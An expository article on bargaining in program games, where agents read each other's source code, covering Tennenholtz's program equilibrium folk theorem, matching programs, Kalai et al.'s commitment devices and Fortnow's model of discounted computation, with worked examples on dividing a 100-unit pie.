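# Bargaining between agents that can read each other's source code: which divisions their programs can sustain

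## What is being divided, and what does it mean to submit a program?

In game theory, bargaining is the problem of two parties who would both gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. A buyer and a seller, for example, may both want a sale but disagree over the price. The standard theory assumes that the parties choose for themselves and that neither can see the other's reasoning. In a small literature going back to the 1980s, researchers have studied what changes if each party hands the decision to a computer program, and each program reads the other's source code before it acts. Such games are called program games.

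### A pie of 100 units

The simplest model of a division has two players and a pie of 100 units. Each player demands a whole number of units from 0 to 100 without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, they are compatible and both players get what they demanded. Units that nobody demanded go to waste. If the demands add up to more than 100, each player gets the disagreement payoff, which is 0 here. A split is the pair of shares the players end up with, player 1's first. Demands of 60 and 40 lead to the split (60, 40), while demands of 60 and 41 lead to (0, 0). Each player cares only about their own share.

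This is the Nash demand game, which goes back to John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953). In an earlier version published by the RAND Corporation, Nash (1950) described two ways to solve a bargaining problem. One is to list general properties that a solution should have and deduce the solution from them. The other is to model the negotiation as a game in which each player acts alone, as the demand game does.

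An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The split (60, 30) is inefficient because player 2 could have had 40 without reducing player 1's share. Of the 10,201 possible pairs of demands, 5,151 are compatible, and the efficient ones are the 101 that use up the whole pie. An efficient split need not be fair, since (99, 1) is as efficient as (50, 50).

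A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices such that neither player could gain by switching while the other stays put. Suppose neither player randomises in the demand game. If player 2 demands some number y below 100, player 1 does best to demand 100 − y, the largest compatible demand, since a lower demand gives up units and a higher one brings 0. The same holds with the players swapped. So if the demands add up to less than 100, the pair is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain by demanding more. If they add up to exactly 100, neither player can gain by changing their demand, so all 101 such pairs are equilibria.

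The remaining pairs of demands add up to more than 100. If the players demand 60 and 70, both get 0, and player 1 would switch to demanding 30, which she would receive. The same argument rules out every clash in which somebody demands less than 100, because the other player could gain by demanding what remains. The only clash that is an equilibrium is (100, 100), since every reply to a demand of 100 brings 0 and neither player has a reason to move. The game therefore has 102 equilibria without randomising, of which 101 cover every possible division of the pie and one leaves both players with 0.

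Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, calls this game "the most natural way to model bargaining" but notes a drawback. If the players can cut the pie anywhere, there is a continuum of equilibria, including 70-30 and 80-20 as well as 50-50. Rasmusen writes that economists who want the game to produce an equal split usually justify it as the only symmetric equilibrium and as a focal point, meaning a solution people choose because it stands out. Symmetry alone does not single out the equal split, though, because the demands (100, 100) are also a symmetric equilibrium.

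Ruling out foolish demands eliminates only three equilibria. Demanding 0 is foolish because it never yields anything, while demanding 50 sometimes does. Once nobody demands 0, demanding 100 never yields anything either. Crossing out both demands removes (100, 100) and the two splits that give everything to one side. In each of the 99 remaining equilibria, a player who changed their demand would do worse.

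Letting the players randomise only adds more equilibria. In one that Rasmusen mentions, both players mix between demanding 30 and demanding 70. A player will do this only if the two demands yield the same amount on average, which happens when the other player demands 30 with probability 3/7. Each player then gets 30 units on average, and with probability 16/49, about a third, both demand 70 and get nothing.

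So the demand game has a selection problem even when the players can't read each other's code. Each player wants to demand whatever the other leaves, and the rules do not determine how much that is.

What programs can do about this depends partly on how badly one player can hurt the other. The minmax payoff is the least that the other player can hold someone to when that person responds as well as possible. If player 2 demands y, player 1's best response gets her 100 − y. Player 2 makes this as small as he can by demanding 100, so player 1's minmax payoff is

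min over y of (100 − y) = 0.

He cannot lower her payoff further by randomising, because no outcome gives either player less than 0. Player 2's minmax payoff is 0 for the same reason. Tennenholtz's 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*, which gave the field its central concept, calls a player's minmax payoff their threat point.

A split is individually rational if it gives each player at least their minmax payoff. With this pie, every split meets this condition, even (0, 100). If player 1 got 10 from a clash instead of 0, player 2 could never hold her below 10, and a split such as (5, 95) would no longer be individually rational.

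### Handing the demand to a program

In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the source code of the other player's program as input and outputs a demand on its player's behalf. If the players submit programs p1 and p2, player 1's demand is p1(p2) and player 2's demand is p2(p1). These demands determine the payoffs as in the original demand game.

The simplest programs make the same demand whatever code they read. Others can use the code in any way. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that a program may even act on whether the fifth character of the other program is an "a", though there is no reason to submit one that does. Tennenholtz traces the possibility of programs reading code to John von Neumann's point in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions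 for the machine and a file that the same program or another one can read and compare.

The players submit their programs simultaneously, as the definition in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) requires. Each program can read the other's source code, but neither player sees the other's program before writing their own. If player 2 could study player 1's finished program first, player 1 could submit a program that always demands 99, and player 2 could do no better than take the last unit.

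The programs must also halt against each other, meaning that each must reach a demand after finitely many steps. Even a simple program can fail to do this. Suppose a program runs the other program to find its demand, then demands the remainder. Against the constant program that demands 60, it demands 40. Against a copy of itself, it runs the copy, which runs another copy, and so on, so it never reaches a demand. Tennenholtz avoids this by restricting players to a language without loops, in which every program halts, and by giving malformed programs a large negative payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that all the available programs halt against one another. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the payoffs undefined for programs that do not halt, then prove that the programs they study do halt.

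A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player's move is to choose a program. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe it as an equilibrium between designers, who choose the agents that will play the underlying game. The definition concerns the designers' incentives. The programs themselves need not calculate anyone's advantage, and the best-known program does not.

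### The matching program

That program comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the effect of readable code is easiest to see. In Oesterheld's version, each of two strangers can either take 1 unit (defect) or give the other player 3 units (cooperate). The payoffs, player 1's first, are these:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

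Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 unit more by defecting than by cooperating. So without programs, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, and each gets 1 unit instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

Now suppose that both players submit the matching program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts are the same, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 1 submits any other text, player 2's program defects, and the most she can get is 1. She therefore has no reason to deviate, and neither does player 2. Mutual cooperation is thus a program equilibrium, even though the players play the game only once.

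This does not depend on trust, and there is no later round in which to retaliate. The text that the other program reads specifies both the reward for matching and the penalty for failing to match. Tennenholtz describes such programs as a rigorous way to give meaning to the promise "I will cooperate if you will cooperate", which in ordinary conversation leaves each side waiting for the other.

Cooperation does not become the only equilibrium, however. If both players submit the program that always defects, neither gains by switching to another. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove more generally that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises becomes a program equilibrium when each action is replaced by the constant program that plays it. A constant program does the same thing whatever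 it reads, so no program can do better against it than the best plain action would. All 102 equilibria of the pie game, including the ruinous one, therefore remain equilibria of the program game, though reading code can add others.

Several people had the idea independently. Cooper and colleagues credit R. Preston McAfee in 1984, Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), a section of Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book on bounded rationality, and Tennenholtz. Howard started from an older argument that two completely rational players who know everything about their situation should cooperate even in a single play. According to Oesterheld, the early papers all found the matching program. Its weakness is that an extra space in one of the two texts makes both programs defect, and later work has looked for programs that do not need identical code.

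### Who can read whose commitments?

In some real cases, submitting a program is fairly literal. Tennenholtz had in mind software agents that act for a user, such as the proxies that bid on eBay. DiGiovanni and colleagues point to smart contracts, blockchain programs that can commit their owners to a transaction depending on what other people's contracts contain. They also mention climate bills that would bind a country to a policy only if other countries' bills had certain terms. Critch and colleagues note that a company can read another company's bylaws. Cooper and colleagues add language models, where a person's prompt could serve as the program.

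Most of these cases fit the program game only loosely. Trading firms already let programs compete for money, but, as Oesterheld concedes, they have every reason to hide the code. Duclaux and colleagues observe that in most practical settings the players have only partial access to one another. Someone may be able to question a deployed model, for example, without seeing its internals. The program game is best treated as the limiting case in which access is complete, so if two parties still fail to agree on a division there, hidden code cannot be the reason.

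Dividing a pie is harder than the Prisoner's Dilemma in one respect. In the dilemma, only one of the four outcomes is better for both players than mutual defection, so two people who write matching programs separately know what the programs should do when they match. The pie has 101 efficient splits, and the two players rank them in opposite orders. Which of those splits can a pair of programs keep stable, and who decides among them?

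## Which splits can programs sustain?

Programs can sustain all 101 efficient splits of the pie and the 5,050 splits that leave part of it unclaimed. Both facts follow from a theorem that Tennenholtz proved in 2004.

### A program for the split (60, 40)

Suppose that both players submit this text:

```
Agreed demands: 60 for player 1, 40 for player 2.
IF the other program's text is identical to this text
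THEN make the agreed demand of the player who submitted this copy
ELSE demand 100.
```

This is the matching program from the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that one copy has to demand 60 and the other 40. Tennenholtz's programming language includes the term MY INDEX, which stands for the number of the player who submitted the program, so two programs with identical text can make different demands.

If both players submit the text, the programs match and the split is (60, 40). If player 1 submits any other text, player 2's program detects the difference and demands 100. If player 1's new program demands 1 or more, the demands are incompatible and she gets 0. If it demands 0, the demands are compatible, but she gets 0 and player 2 gets the whole pie. Randomising doesn't help her, because every possible demand gives her 0. Any deviation therefore reduces her payoff from 60 to 0, and by the same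 reasoning any deviation by player 2 reduces his from 40 to 0.

Player 2's program punishes even deviations that leave player 1's demand unchanged. If she submits a constant program that demands 60, as the matching program would have, his program still demands 100, because it compares the programs' texts, not their demands, and both players get nothing. Someone bargaining in person would be unlikely to carry out this threat, since he could still get 40 against a demand of 60. Player 2's threat works because he submits his program in advance and cannot withdraw it after it has read hers.

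The same argument works for any non-negative demands a and b with a + b at most 100, not only for 60 and 40. A player who deviates gets 0, which is never more than the agreed share, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. Programs can therefore sustain all 5,151 compatible pairs of demands.

The splits that programs can sustain include lopsided ones such as (99, 1), where player 2 keeps to the shared text because 1 unit is better than none. They also include wasteful ones such as (30, 30), which is unstable in the ordinary demand game because either player could demand 70 instead. Here, a program that demands 70 has a different text, so the other program responds by demanding 100 and the player who deviated gets nothing. In 4,950 of the 5,151 splits, both players get at least 1 unit, so each would strictly lose by changing the text. In the other 201, at least one player gets 0 and would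 neither lose nor gain by changing it.

All this assumes that both players submit the program for the same split. If one submits the program for (60, 40) and the other submits the program for (50, 50), both programs demand 100. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching programs alone, but two players writing their programs separately may not reach one.

### The general theorem

Tennenholtz proved that, in every game with finitely many actions, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the pairs that are both feasible and individually rational. He counts a pair of payoffs as feasible if the players can get it on average when each randomises over actions independently. Cooper and colleagues call this condition "feasible (without correlation)", because it excludes payoffs that the players could reach only by acting on a shared coin toss. Economists call a result of this kind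 a folk theorem, after an older one about repeated games.

For two players the proof has two halves. Write v₁ and v₂ for the players' minmax payoffs.

The first half shows that programs can reach every such pair of payoffs. Suppose that the actions s₁ and s₂, which may be randomised, give the players u₁ and u₂ on average, with u₁ ≥ v₁ and u₂ ≥ v₂. Let m₂ be the action with which player 2 holds player 1 down to v₁, and let m₁ be the action with which player 1 holds player 2 down to v₂. Both players submit the same text, which contains all four actions. The programs play s₁ and s₂ if their texts match, and m₁ and m₂ if they differ. If player 1 submits a different program, she faces m₂ and gets at most v₁, which is no more than u₁. The same holds for player 2. In the pie game, both punishing actions are to demand 100.

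The second half shows that programs can reach nothing else. Once the programs have read each other, each one outputs an action or draws one with its own random numbers. The two draws are independent, so the resulting payoffs are feasible. It remains to show that an equilibrium cannot give player 1 less than v₁. By von Neumann's minimax theorem,

max over s₁ of min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂) = min over s₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂) = v₁.

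The left-hand side means that player 1 has some randomised action that brings her at least v₁ on average, whatever player 2 does. She can submit a constant program that plays it. Player 2's program can read the probabilities in her code but cannot predict the draw, so she still gets at least v₁ on average. No equilibrium can therefore give her less than v₁, because she would gain by switching to this program.

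Tennenholtz's own construction works for any number of players. For each player who might deviate, the common text lists what every other player should do to punish that player. He also notes that a computer stores probabilities only to a certain number of digits, so programs reach some of these payoffs only approximately.

### What do programs add to the demand game?

The theorem shows how much readable code can achieve in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in the demand game.

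If nobody randomises, bargaining through programs that can read each other's source code raises the number of splits that can occur in equilibrium from 102 to 5,151. All 5,049 additional splits waste part of the pie.

Even these payoffs are available on average in the ordinary game, if the players randomise. For any target (a, b) with a + b below 100, player 1 randomises between demanding a and 100 − b, and player 2 between demanding b and 100 − a. Each player's higher demand is exactly what the other's lower demand leaves.

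Let q be the probability that player 2 demands b. If player 1 demands a, her demand is compatible with both of his, so she gets a for certain. If she demands 100 − b, it is compatible only with b, so she gets (100 − b)q on average. For her to randomise, the two amounts must be equal, which requires

q = a / (100 − b).

By the same argument, player 1 must demand a with probability

p = b / (100 − a).

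For the target (30, 60), player 1 chooses between 30 and 40, and player 2 between 60 and 70. The formulas give p = 60/70 = 6/7 and q = 30/40 = 3/4. So player 1 demands 30 six times in seven, player 2 demands 60 three times in four, and the four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| Demands | Probability | Split |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 60 | 18/28 | (30, 60) |
| 40 and 60 | 3/28 | (40, 60) |
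| 30 and 70 | 6/28 | (30, 70) |
| 40 and 70 | 1/28 | (0, 0) |

Player 1 averages 30 and player 2 averages 60, and neither can do better with another demand. If player 1 demands less than 30, she gets less. If she demands between 30 and 40, she succeeds only against a demand of 60, so she averages less than 40 × 3/4 = 30. If she demands more than 40, the players always clash. The corresponding check for player 2 gives the same result, so this is an equilibrium. In it, the players clash once in 28 plays.

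Rasmusen lists this pair of mixtures among the game's many equilibria. Connell and Rasmusen, in *Splitting a Pie*, explain why each player's average payoff equals that player's lower demand. A player's lowest demand never causes a clash, so the player is sure to receive it, and any other demand the player is willing to make must bring the same amount on average.

When the players can cut the pie anywhere, Connell and Rasmusen describe an equilibrium in which both demand 30 with probability 3/7 and spread the remaining probability over demands x between 30 and 70, with density 30/(100 − x)². Each gets 30 on average, the same as when both mix only between 30 and 70. Their demands clash in about one play in four instead of one in three, but they leave more of the pie unclaimed when they agree.

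The formulas for p and q also work when the target gives somebody 0 and wastes part of the pie, and the efficient splits need no randomising. So for each of the 5,151 splits that matching programs can sustain, the ordinary game has an equilibrium with the same average payoffs. The only exceptions involve fractional averages. If player 1's program draws 30 or 31 with equal probability while player 2's demands 60, the averages are (30.5, 60). The ordinary game has no equilibrium with these averages when demands are whole numbers, because in any equilibrium where both players get something, each player's average equals their lowest demand. If the players can divide the pie at any point, the two sets of payoffs are the same.

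Programs do add certainty here. With matching programs the players get (30, 60) every time, whereas by randomising they sometimes get more and sometimes get nothing. A player who cares only about the average will be indifferent, but one who dislikes risk will prefer the programs. Programs also give player 1 a stronger reason to stick to the equilibrium. When the players randomise, both of her demands bring her 30 on average, so she loses nothing by changing the probabilities 6/7 and 1/7, whereas she loses 30 units if she changes the text of her matching program.

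Any efficient split of a pie like this one is self-enforcing even without access to source code, so the wide range of splits the theorem allows here has little to do with programs reading each other. Programs make a larger difference when the players cannot divide the pie.

### When the pie cannot be cut

Suppose the 100 units come as a single block, so each player can demand only 0 or 100. In the ordinary game, if player 2 demands 0 even occasionally, player 1 does best by always demanding 100, which leaves player 2 with nothing. The same holds with the roles reversed, so at least one player gets 0 in every equilibrium.

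Matching programs improve on this. Suppose each program demands 100 if the two texts differ, and otherwise tosses its own coin, demanding 100 on heads and 0 on tails. Each player then gets the block with probability 1/4, or 25 units on average, and a deviator gets 0. But because the coins are separate, half the time both programs demand 100 or both demand 0, and neither player gets the block. If the players could act on a single coin, one or the other would always get the block, and each would average 50. Independent randomising cannot produce this, so no Tennenholtz program equilibrium reaches (50, 50) here.

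Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a draft from 2007, illustrate the gap with a game in which two firms decide whether to enter a market:

| | Firm 2 enters | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 enters | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Entering is better for each firm whatever the other does, so without programs both enter and each gets 1. That is also each firm's minmax payoff. No single cell of the table gives both firms more than 1.

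If matching programs make each firm enter with probability p, independently of the other, each firm averages

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 10 = 10p − 9p².

This is largest at p = 5/9, where it equals 2 7/9. Both firms still enter in 25 plays out of 81, and both stay out in 16. Firms that meet repeatedly could take turns having the market to themselves and average 5 each, but these firms play only once.

A public coin toss is not enough by itself. If firm 2 lost the toss, it would be supposed to stay out and get 0, but it could enter anyway and get 1. The firms need a coin that neither can rig and a commitment to abide by the result. In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), the published version of the draft, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues supply both with what they call commitment devices.

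A commitment device, such as a program, must choose its action in response to the other player's device, not to the action that device ends up choosing. Kalai and colleagues show why with two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. Two programs that run each other forever have a similar problem. The shops avoid it if every advertisement has to name a definite price for each advertisement that the competitor might place.

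Their construction uses a jointly controlled lottery, a technique they take from earlier work by Manuel Blum and by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. In the entry game it goes like this:

1. Each firm submits a device with three parts, without seeing the other firm's. The parts are a plan, which assigns a probability to every cell of the table, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action.
2. Both firms write down the same plan, under which firm 1 enters alone with probability 1/2 and firm 2 enters alone with probability 1/2. Each firm draws its number at random, with every value equally likely, and names entering as its fallback.
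3. If the plans differ, both devices play their fallback actions.
4. If the plans are the same, the devices add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. If the result is below 0.5, firm 1 enters and firm 2 stays out. Otherwise firm 2 enters and firm 1 stays out.

Suppose firm 1 submits 0.83 and firm 2 submits 0.41. The sum is 1.24, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.24, so firm 1 gets the market. Had firm 1 submitted 0.30 instead, the sum would have been 0.71 and firm 2 would have got the market. Firm 1's number affects the outcome, but firm 1 cannot use it to improve its chances. If firm 2's number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then so is the remainder, whatever number firm 1 picks, and even a firm 1 that always submits 0.30 gets the market half the time.

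Each firm averages 5. If a firm writes down a different plan, it triggers the fallback actions, so its competitor enters and it gets at most 1. Neither firm therefore gains by changing its plan or its number, and (5, 5) is an equilibrium. The firms can reach any average payoffs in the triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, 9) and (9, 1) by changing the probabilities in the plan. The same lottery gives each player an average of 50 from the pie that can't be cut.

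Kalai and colleagues prove that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a single set of devices whose equilibria yield all the individually rational payoffs, including those that need a shared coin. Using a device is voluntary. Either player may instead choose an action of the original game directly, and the other player's device cannot react to which action it is. A player who declines to commit therefore does not reveal their action to the other device, but still faces its fallback.

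This is a larger set of payoffs than Tennenholtz's, even though his programs can randomise and these devices cannot. It is larger because Kalai and colleagues let players pick a device at random, which supplies the numbers for the lottery, while Tennenholtz considers players who each settle on one program. Fortnow, a computer scientist, later pointed out that Tennenholtz's model allows the same extension if the players may choose their programs at random.

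A simpler lottery works in a case closer to bargaining, where two people must decide who gets one indivisible item. Kalai and colleagues give the example of custody of a child. Each person can insist or yield. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the one who yields gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. They sign a contract, and each adds a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. Under the contract, player 1 insists and player 2 yields if the numbers match, and they swap roles if the numbers differ. A player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability averages 2.5, whatever the other writes.

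Cryptography can replace the envelopes. Each person openly submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody knows a practical way for the other side to tell which, but the person who built the number can later prove how many primes it has by revealing them.

Joint lotteries change very little for the ordinary pie of 100 units. The players can average (60.5, 39.5) by tossing a fair coin between (60, 40) and (61, 39). But any average of splits still consists of non-negative shares that add up to at most 100, so the players can agree on that division directly if they can cut the pie finely enough.

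The construction needs infinitely many devices to reach every such payoff exactly. Kalai and colleagues prove that a finite set suffices only if the feasible and individually rational payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and the payoffs for the pie form a triangle. This hardly matters in practice, because if the lottery numbers are multiples of 1/n, a finite set of devices handles every plan whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n.

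A more serious restriction concerns punishment, because in some games a player can hold the other down to the minmax payoff only by randomising. Kalai and colleagues describe a trend setter who wants to wear a different style from a copier, while the copier wants to wear the same one. The trend setter can limit the copier by tossing a coin between two styles, but this fails if the copier finds out which style came up. A device must name a definite fallback action, so the trend setter has to toss the coin before submitting the device, which then contains the result. Kalai and colleagues deal with this by excluding devices that react to the other's fallback, but a program that reads complete source code could react to it.

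### When computing time is costly

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, removes most of the restrictions on programs. Players may submit any program, including one that never halts. If a player's program takes t steps, Fortnow multiplies that player's payoff by δᵗ, where δ is slightly below 1. A player whose program never halts gets 0, and the other player gets the best payoff that their own action could have brought.

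Fortnow suggests thinking of δ as about 1 − 10⁻¹². With that discount factor, a program that needs 10,000 steps to compare two texts reduces a share of 60 units to about 59.9999994. Once player 1 expects the texts to match, she would gain slightly by skipping the comparison. But she would have to delete it from her program, so the texts would no longer match and player 2's program would punish her. Both players therefore keep running the comparison, even though the texts always match.

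The equilibrium programs work much like the earlier ones. If the texts match, they carry out the agreed plan. If the plan needs a lottery, each player includes a random string of bits in the program, and only these strings may differ between the two texts. Each program reads the other's string and uses a fixed rule to combine the two into an outcome. With one bit each, for instance, equal bits could mean that firm 1 enters the market and unequal bits that firm 2 does. The players write their strings simultaneously, so neither can fit a string to the other's. A program designed to exploit what it read would differ from the agreed text in other places, so the texts would not match.

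If the texts don't match, the program runs the deviating program to find out which action it chooses, then picks the most damaging reply. This makes punishment harsher than in Tennenholtz's model. Fortnow lets players choose their programs at random, but the programs must be deterministic, so the other side can predict their actions exactly. For example, in one game player 1 gets 100 if the two players name different sides of a coin and 0 if they name the same side. She can secure 50 on average by randomising in secret. If player 2's program can run hers first, it will name the same side every time and she can secure nothing.

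Individual rationality then sets a lower floor, which is the most a player can get with a single fixed action when the other side responds in the way that is worst for that player. Fortnow proves that programs can sustain any average payoffs down to this floor, including payoffs that need a shared coin. The theorem applies to games with non-negative payoffs in which each player can do better than the floor. Programs can get within any chosen margin of the target if computation reduces payoffs by a small enough amount. They cannot always reach it exactly, because computation reduces payoffs and there are fewer possible programs than possible probabilities.

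For the pie game the harsher punishment makes no difference, since nobody could get less than 0 to begin with. The condition about doing better than the floor holds as well, because either player could get up to 100. Where it fails, even a minute cost of computing can undo an agreement. Fortnow's example is this game, with player 1 choosing the row:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| D | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

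The players could average payoffs of (1, 3) if player 2 always chose R and player 1 chose U two-thirds of the time. But player 1 can never get more than 1, and U gives her 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore can't punish her for playing U, so she plays it at once to save time, and player 2 then prefers L. Fortnow shows that no equilibrium comes close to (1, 3), however small the penalty for computing time.

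Programs can also create a stable division where the ordinary game has none. In Fortnow's largest-integer game, each player names a whole number, the larger number wins $100, and equal numbers split the money. Without programs there is no equilibrium, because however one player chooses a number, even at random, the other can name one large enough to win almost every time. Tennenholtz's programs don't create an equilibrium either. In Fortnow's model, both players can submit a program that names 1 if the two programs' texts match, and otherwise runs the other program and names a number one higher than its answer. When both submit this program, each gets $50, minus a tiny deduction for computing time. A player who submits a different program either loses to the higher number or never finishes computing.

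## How much does this resemble a folk theorem for bargaining?

Tennenholtz's theorem has almost the same form as the much older folk theorem for repeated games. In both, the players can sustain nearly any division because they can punish whoever departs from it. The theorems differ in when the punishment comes and what makes a player carry it out.

### The theorem for repeated games

In a repeated game, two players play the same game infinitely many times, and before each round they see all earlier moves. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) give the standard folk theorem in *A Course in Game Theory*. If the players care only about their long-run average payoff, the Nash equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible pairs that give each player at least their minmax payoff. The same is approximately true if the players discount later rounds only slightly.

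Suppose that the players divide a new pie of 100 units in every round and plan to demand 30 each. If either of them ever demands anything else, both demand 100 in every round after that. Player 1 can still demand 70 in the first round and get it, because player 2 finds out only afterwards. From then on she gets 0. Let δ be what a unit in the next round is worth to her now. Keeping to the plan is worth

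30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30 / (1 − δ),

and deviating is worth 70. She keeps to the plan only if δ is at least 4/7.

A repeated game needs patient players because the gain from deviating arrives before the punishment. Matching programs sustain (30, 30) in a single round, however impatient the players are, because player 2's program reads the deviation in player 1's code before making its demand, so player 1 never collects the 70 units.

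Matching programs can also cooperate in a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas two people who play it a known number of times, even a thousand, defect in every round of every equilibrium. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. That leaves no threat to deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate immediate punishment with a divorce. The spouses face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each may hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Lawyers know each other's type, so a husband who replaces his flexible lawyer with a tough one meets aggression at once. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good for each spouse as any alternative, whatever the other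 spouse does.

The conditions on payoffs differ only in that players in a repeated game can reach any average of the outcomes by taking turns, while programs that play once need a joint lottery to reach some of those averages.

### Is the punishment credible?

Game theorists call a threat credible if the player who made it would still want to carry it out when the time came. A Nash equilibrium does not require threats to be credible, so economists often look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies remain best replies to each other at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if both players follow those strategies.

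In some repeated games this requires much more complicated strategies. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a game in which player 1 should respond to a deviation with two rounds of punishment. She gets 0 in each of those rounds if she punishes and 1 in each if she lets the deviation pass. Either way she gets 2 in every later round, so she would rather not punish. To make her do it, player 2 must threaten to punish her for failing to punish him, she must threaten to punish him if he doesn't carry out that threat, and so on. When players discount the future, these nested punishments can grow so long that the threats stop working, and the strategies have to reward the punisher instead.

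Punishing is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting is a player's best move anyway. In the pie game, a player loses something by punishing. If player 1's program always demands 60, player 2's matching program gives up the 40 units he could still have had. He would not choose to do this at that moment, so the punishment is not credible, but his program binds him to it.

The theorem therefore depends on how firmly a program binds its owner. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, define a commitment as an action that irrevocably restricts an agent's later choices. They share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often people can make one, since an opponent can dismiss a "final offer" as bluster. If player 2 could switch his program off after seeing hers, he would accept the 40 units, and player 1, expecting this, could have demanded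 99. A smart contract that nobody can alter meets the definition, but a negotiating agent does not if its owner reads the transcript and can step in.

### How readable code can create a bargaining problem

The pie game has a division problem with or without programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the problem appears only once the players can read each other's code. Take these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
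|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Cooperating always costs a player 2 units and brings the other player 3. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their average payoffs are

u₁ = 2 − 2p + 3q and u₂ = 2 − 2q + 3p.

Without programs, each player sets their own probability to 0, and (2, 2) is the only stable outcome, so the players have nothing to bargain over.

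With programs, Tennenholtz's theorem makes every outcome stable that gives both players at least 2. The efficient outcomes are those in which at least one player always cooperates, because if both probabilities are below 1, raising both by the same amount benefits both players. Suppose that player 1 always cooperates. The payoffs are then (3q, 5 − 2q), and player 1 gets at least 2 as long as q is at least 2/3. Swapping the players gives the other half of the range:

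| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| always | 2 times in 3 | 2, 3.67 |
| always | 5 times in 6 | 2.5, 3.33 |
| always | always | 3, 3 |
| 5 times in 6 | always | 3.33, 2.5 |
| 2 times in 3 | always | 3.67, 2 |

Player 1 prefers the outcomes further down the table, and player 2 prefers those further up. They have to settle which of them may defect, and how often.

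To sustain the second row, both players submit a text under which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates five times in six if the texts match, and both defect if they don't. Player 1 can see in the code that player 2 will defect one time in six while she cooperates. She still does best to submit the same text, because it brings her 2.5 on average and any other text brings her at most 2.

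In a dilemma like this one, mutual cooperation is the obvious choice for matching programs only if they do not randomise. Similarly, the spouses in Kalai and colleagues' example have nothing to argue about only because there is one kind of flexible lawyer for hire. If some lawyers cooperated only with colleagues who accepted an occasional act of aggression, each spouse would want that arrangement to favour them.

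Readable code does not make either player worse off here. If their programs' texts do not match, both programs defect and the players get (2, 2), as they would have without programs. In the pie game, the players lose all 100 units if the texts do not match.

### Nash's uncertain pie

Some theories of bargaining predict a single split. In 1953, Nash derived one from the demand game by assuming that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, a change economists call smoothing.

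Let p(x, y) be the probability that demands of x and y are compatible. It is 1 when the demands are safely small and 0 when they are much too large, and it falls smoothly in between. With a disagreement payoff of 0, player 1 chooses x to maximise x · p(x, y), and player 2 chooses y to maximise y · p(x, y). As Binmore and colleagues show, an equilibrium in which the players have some chance of agreeing must satisfy

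p + x · ∂p/∂x = 0 and p + y · ∂p/∂y = 0.

If only the total of the two demands matters, as with a pie of uncertain size, the two derivatives are equal and so x = y. In general, as the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution, the split that maximises the product of the players' gains over disagreement.

For example, suppose the pie could be anywhere from 98 to 102 units, with the probability highest at 100 and falling in a straight line to zero at both ends. The players can demand any amount, including fractions. In the only equilibrium with a chance of agreement, each demands about 49.04, and their demands exceed the pie less than once in a thousand plays. Now suppose they demanded 60 and 38.08 instead, which add up to the same total. If either player asked for another 0.01 units, the chance of agreement would fall by about 0.0002. Player 1 would lose about 0.012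 units on average from that fall, more than the 0.01 she gains, so she should ask for less. Player 2 would lose only about 0.008, so he should ask for more. Rasmusen's intuition is that whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown, and so has less reason to be tough.

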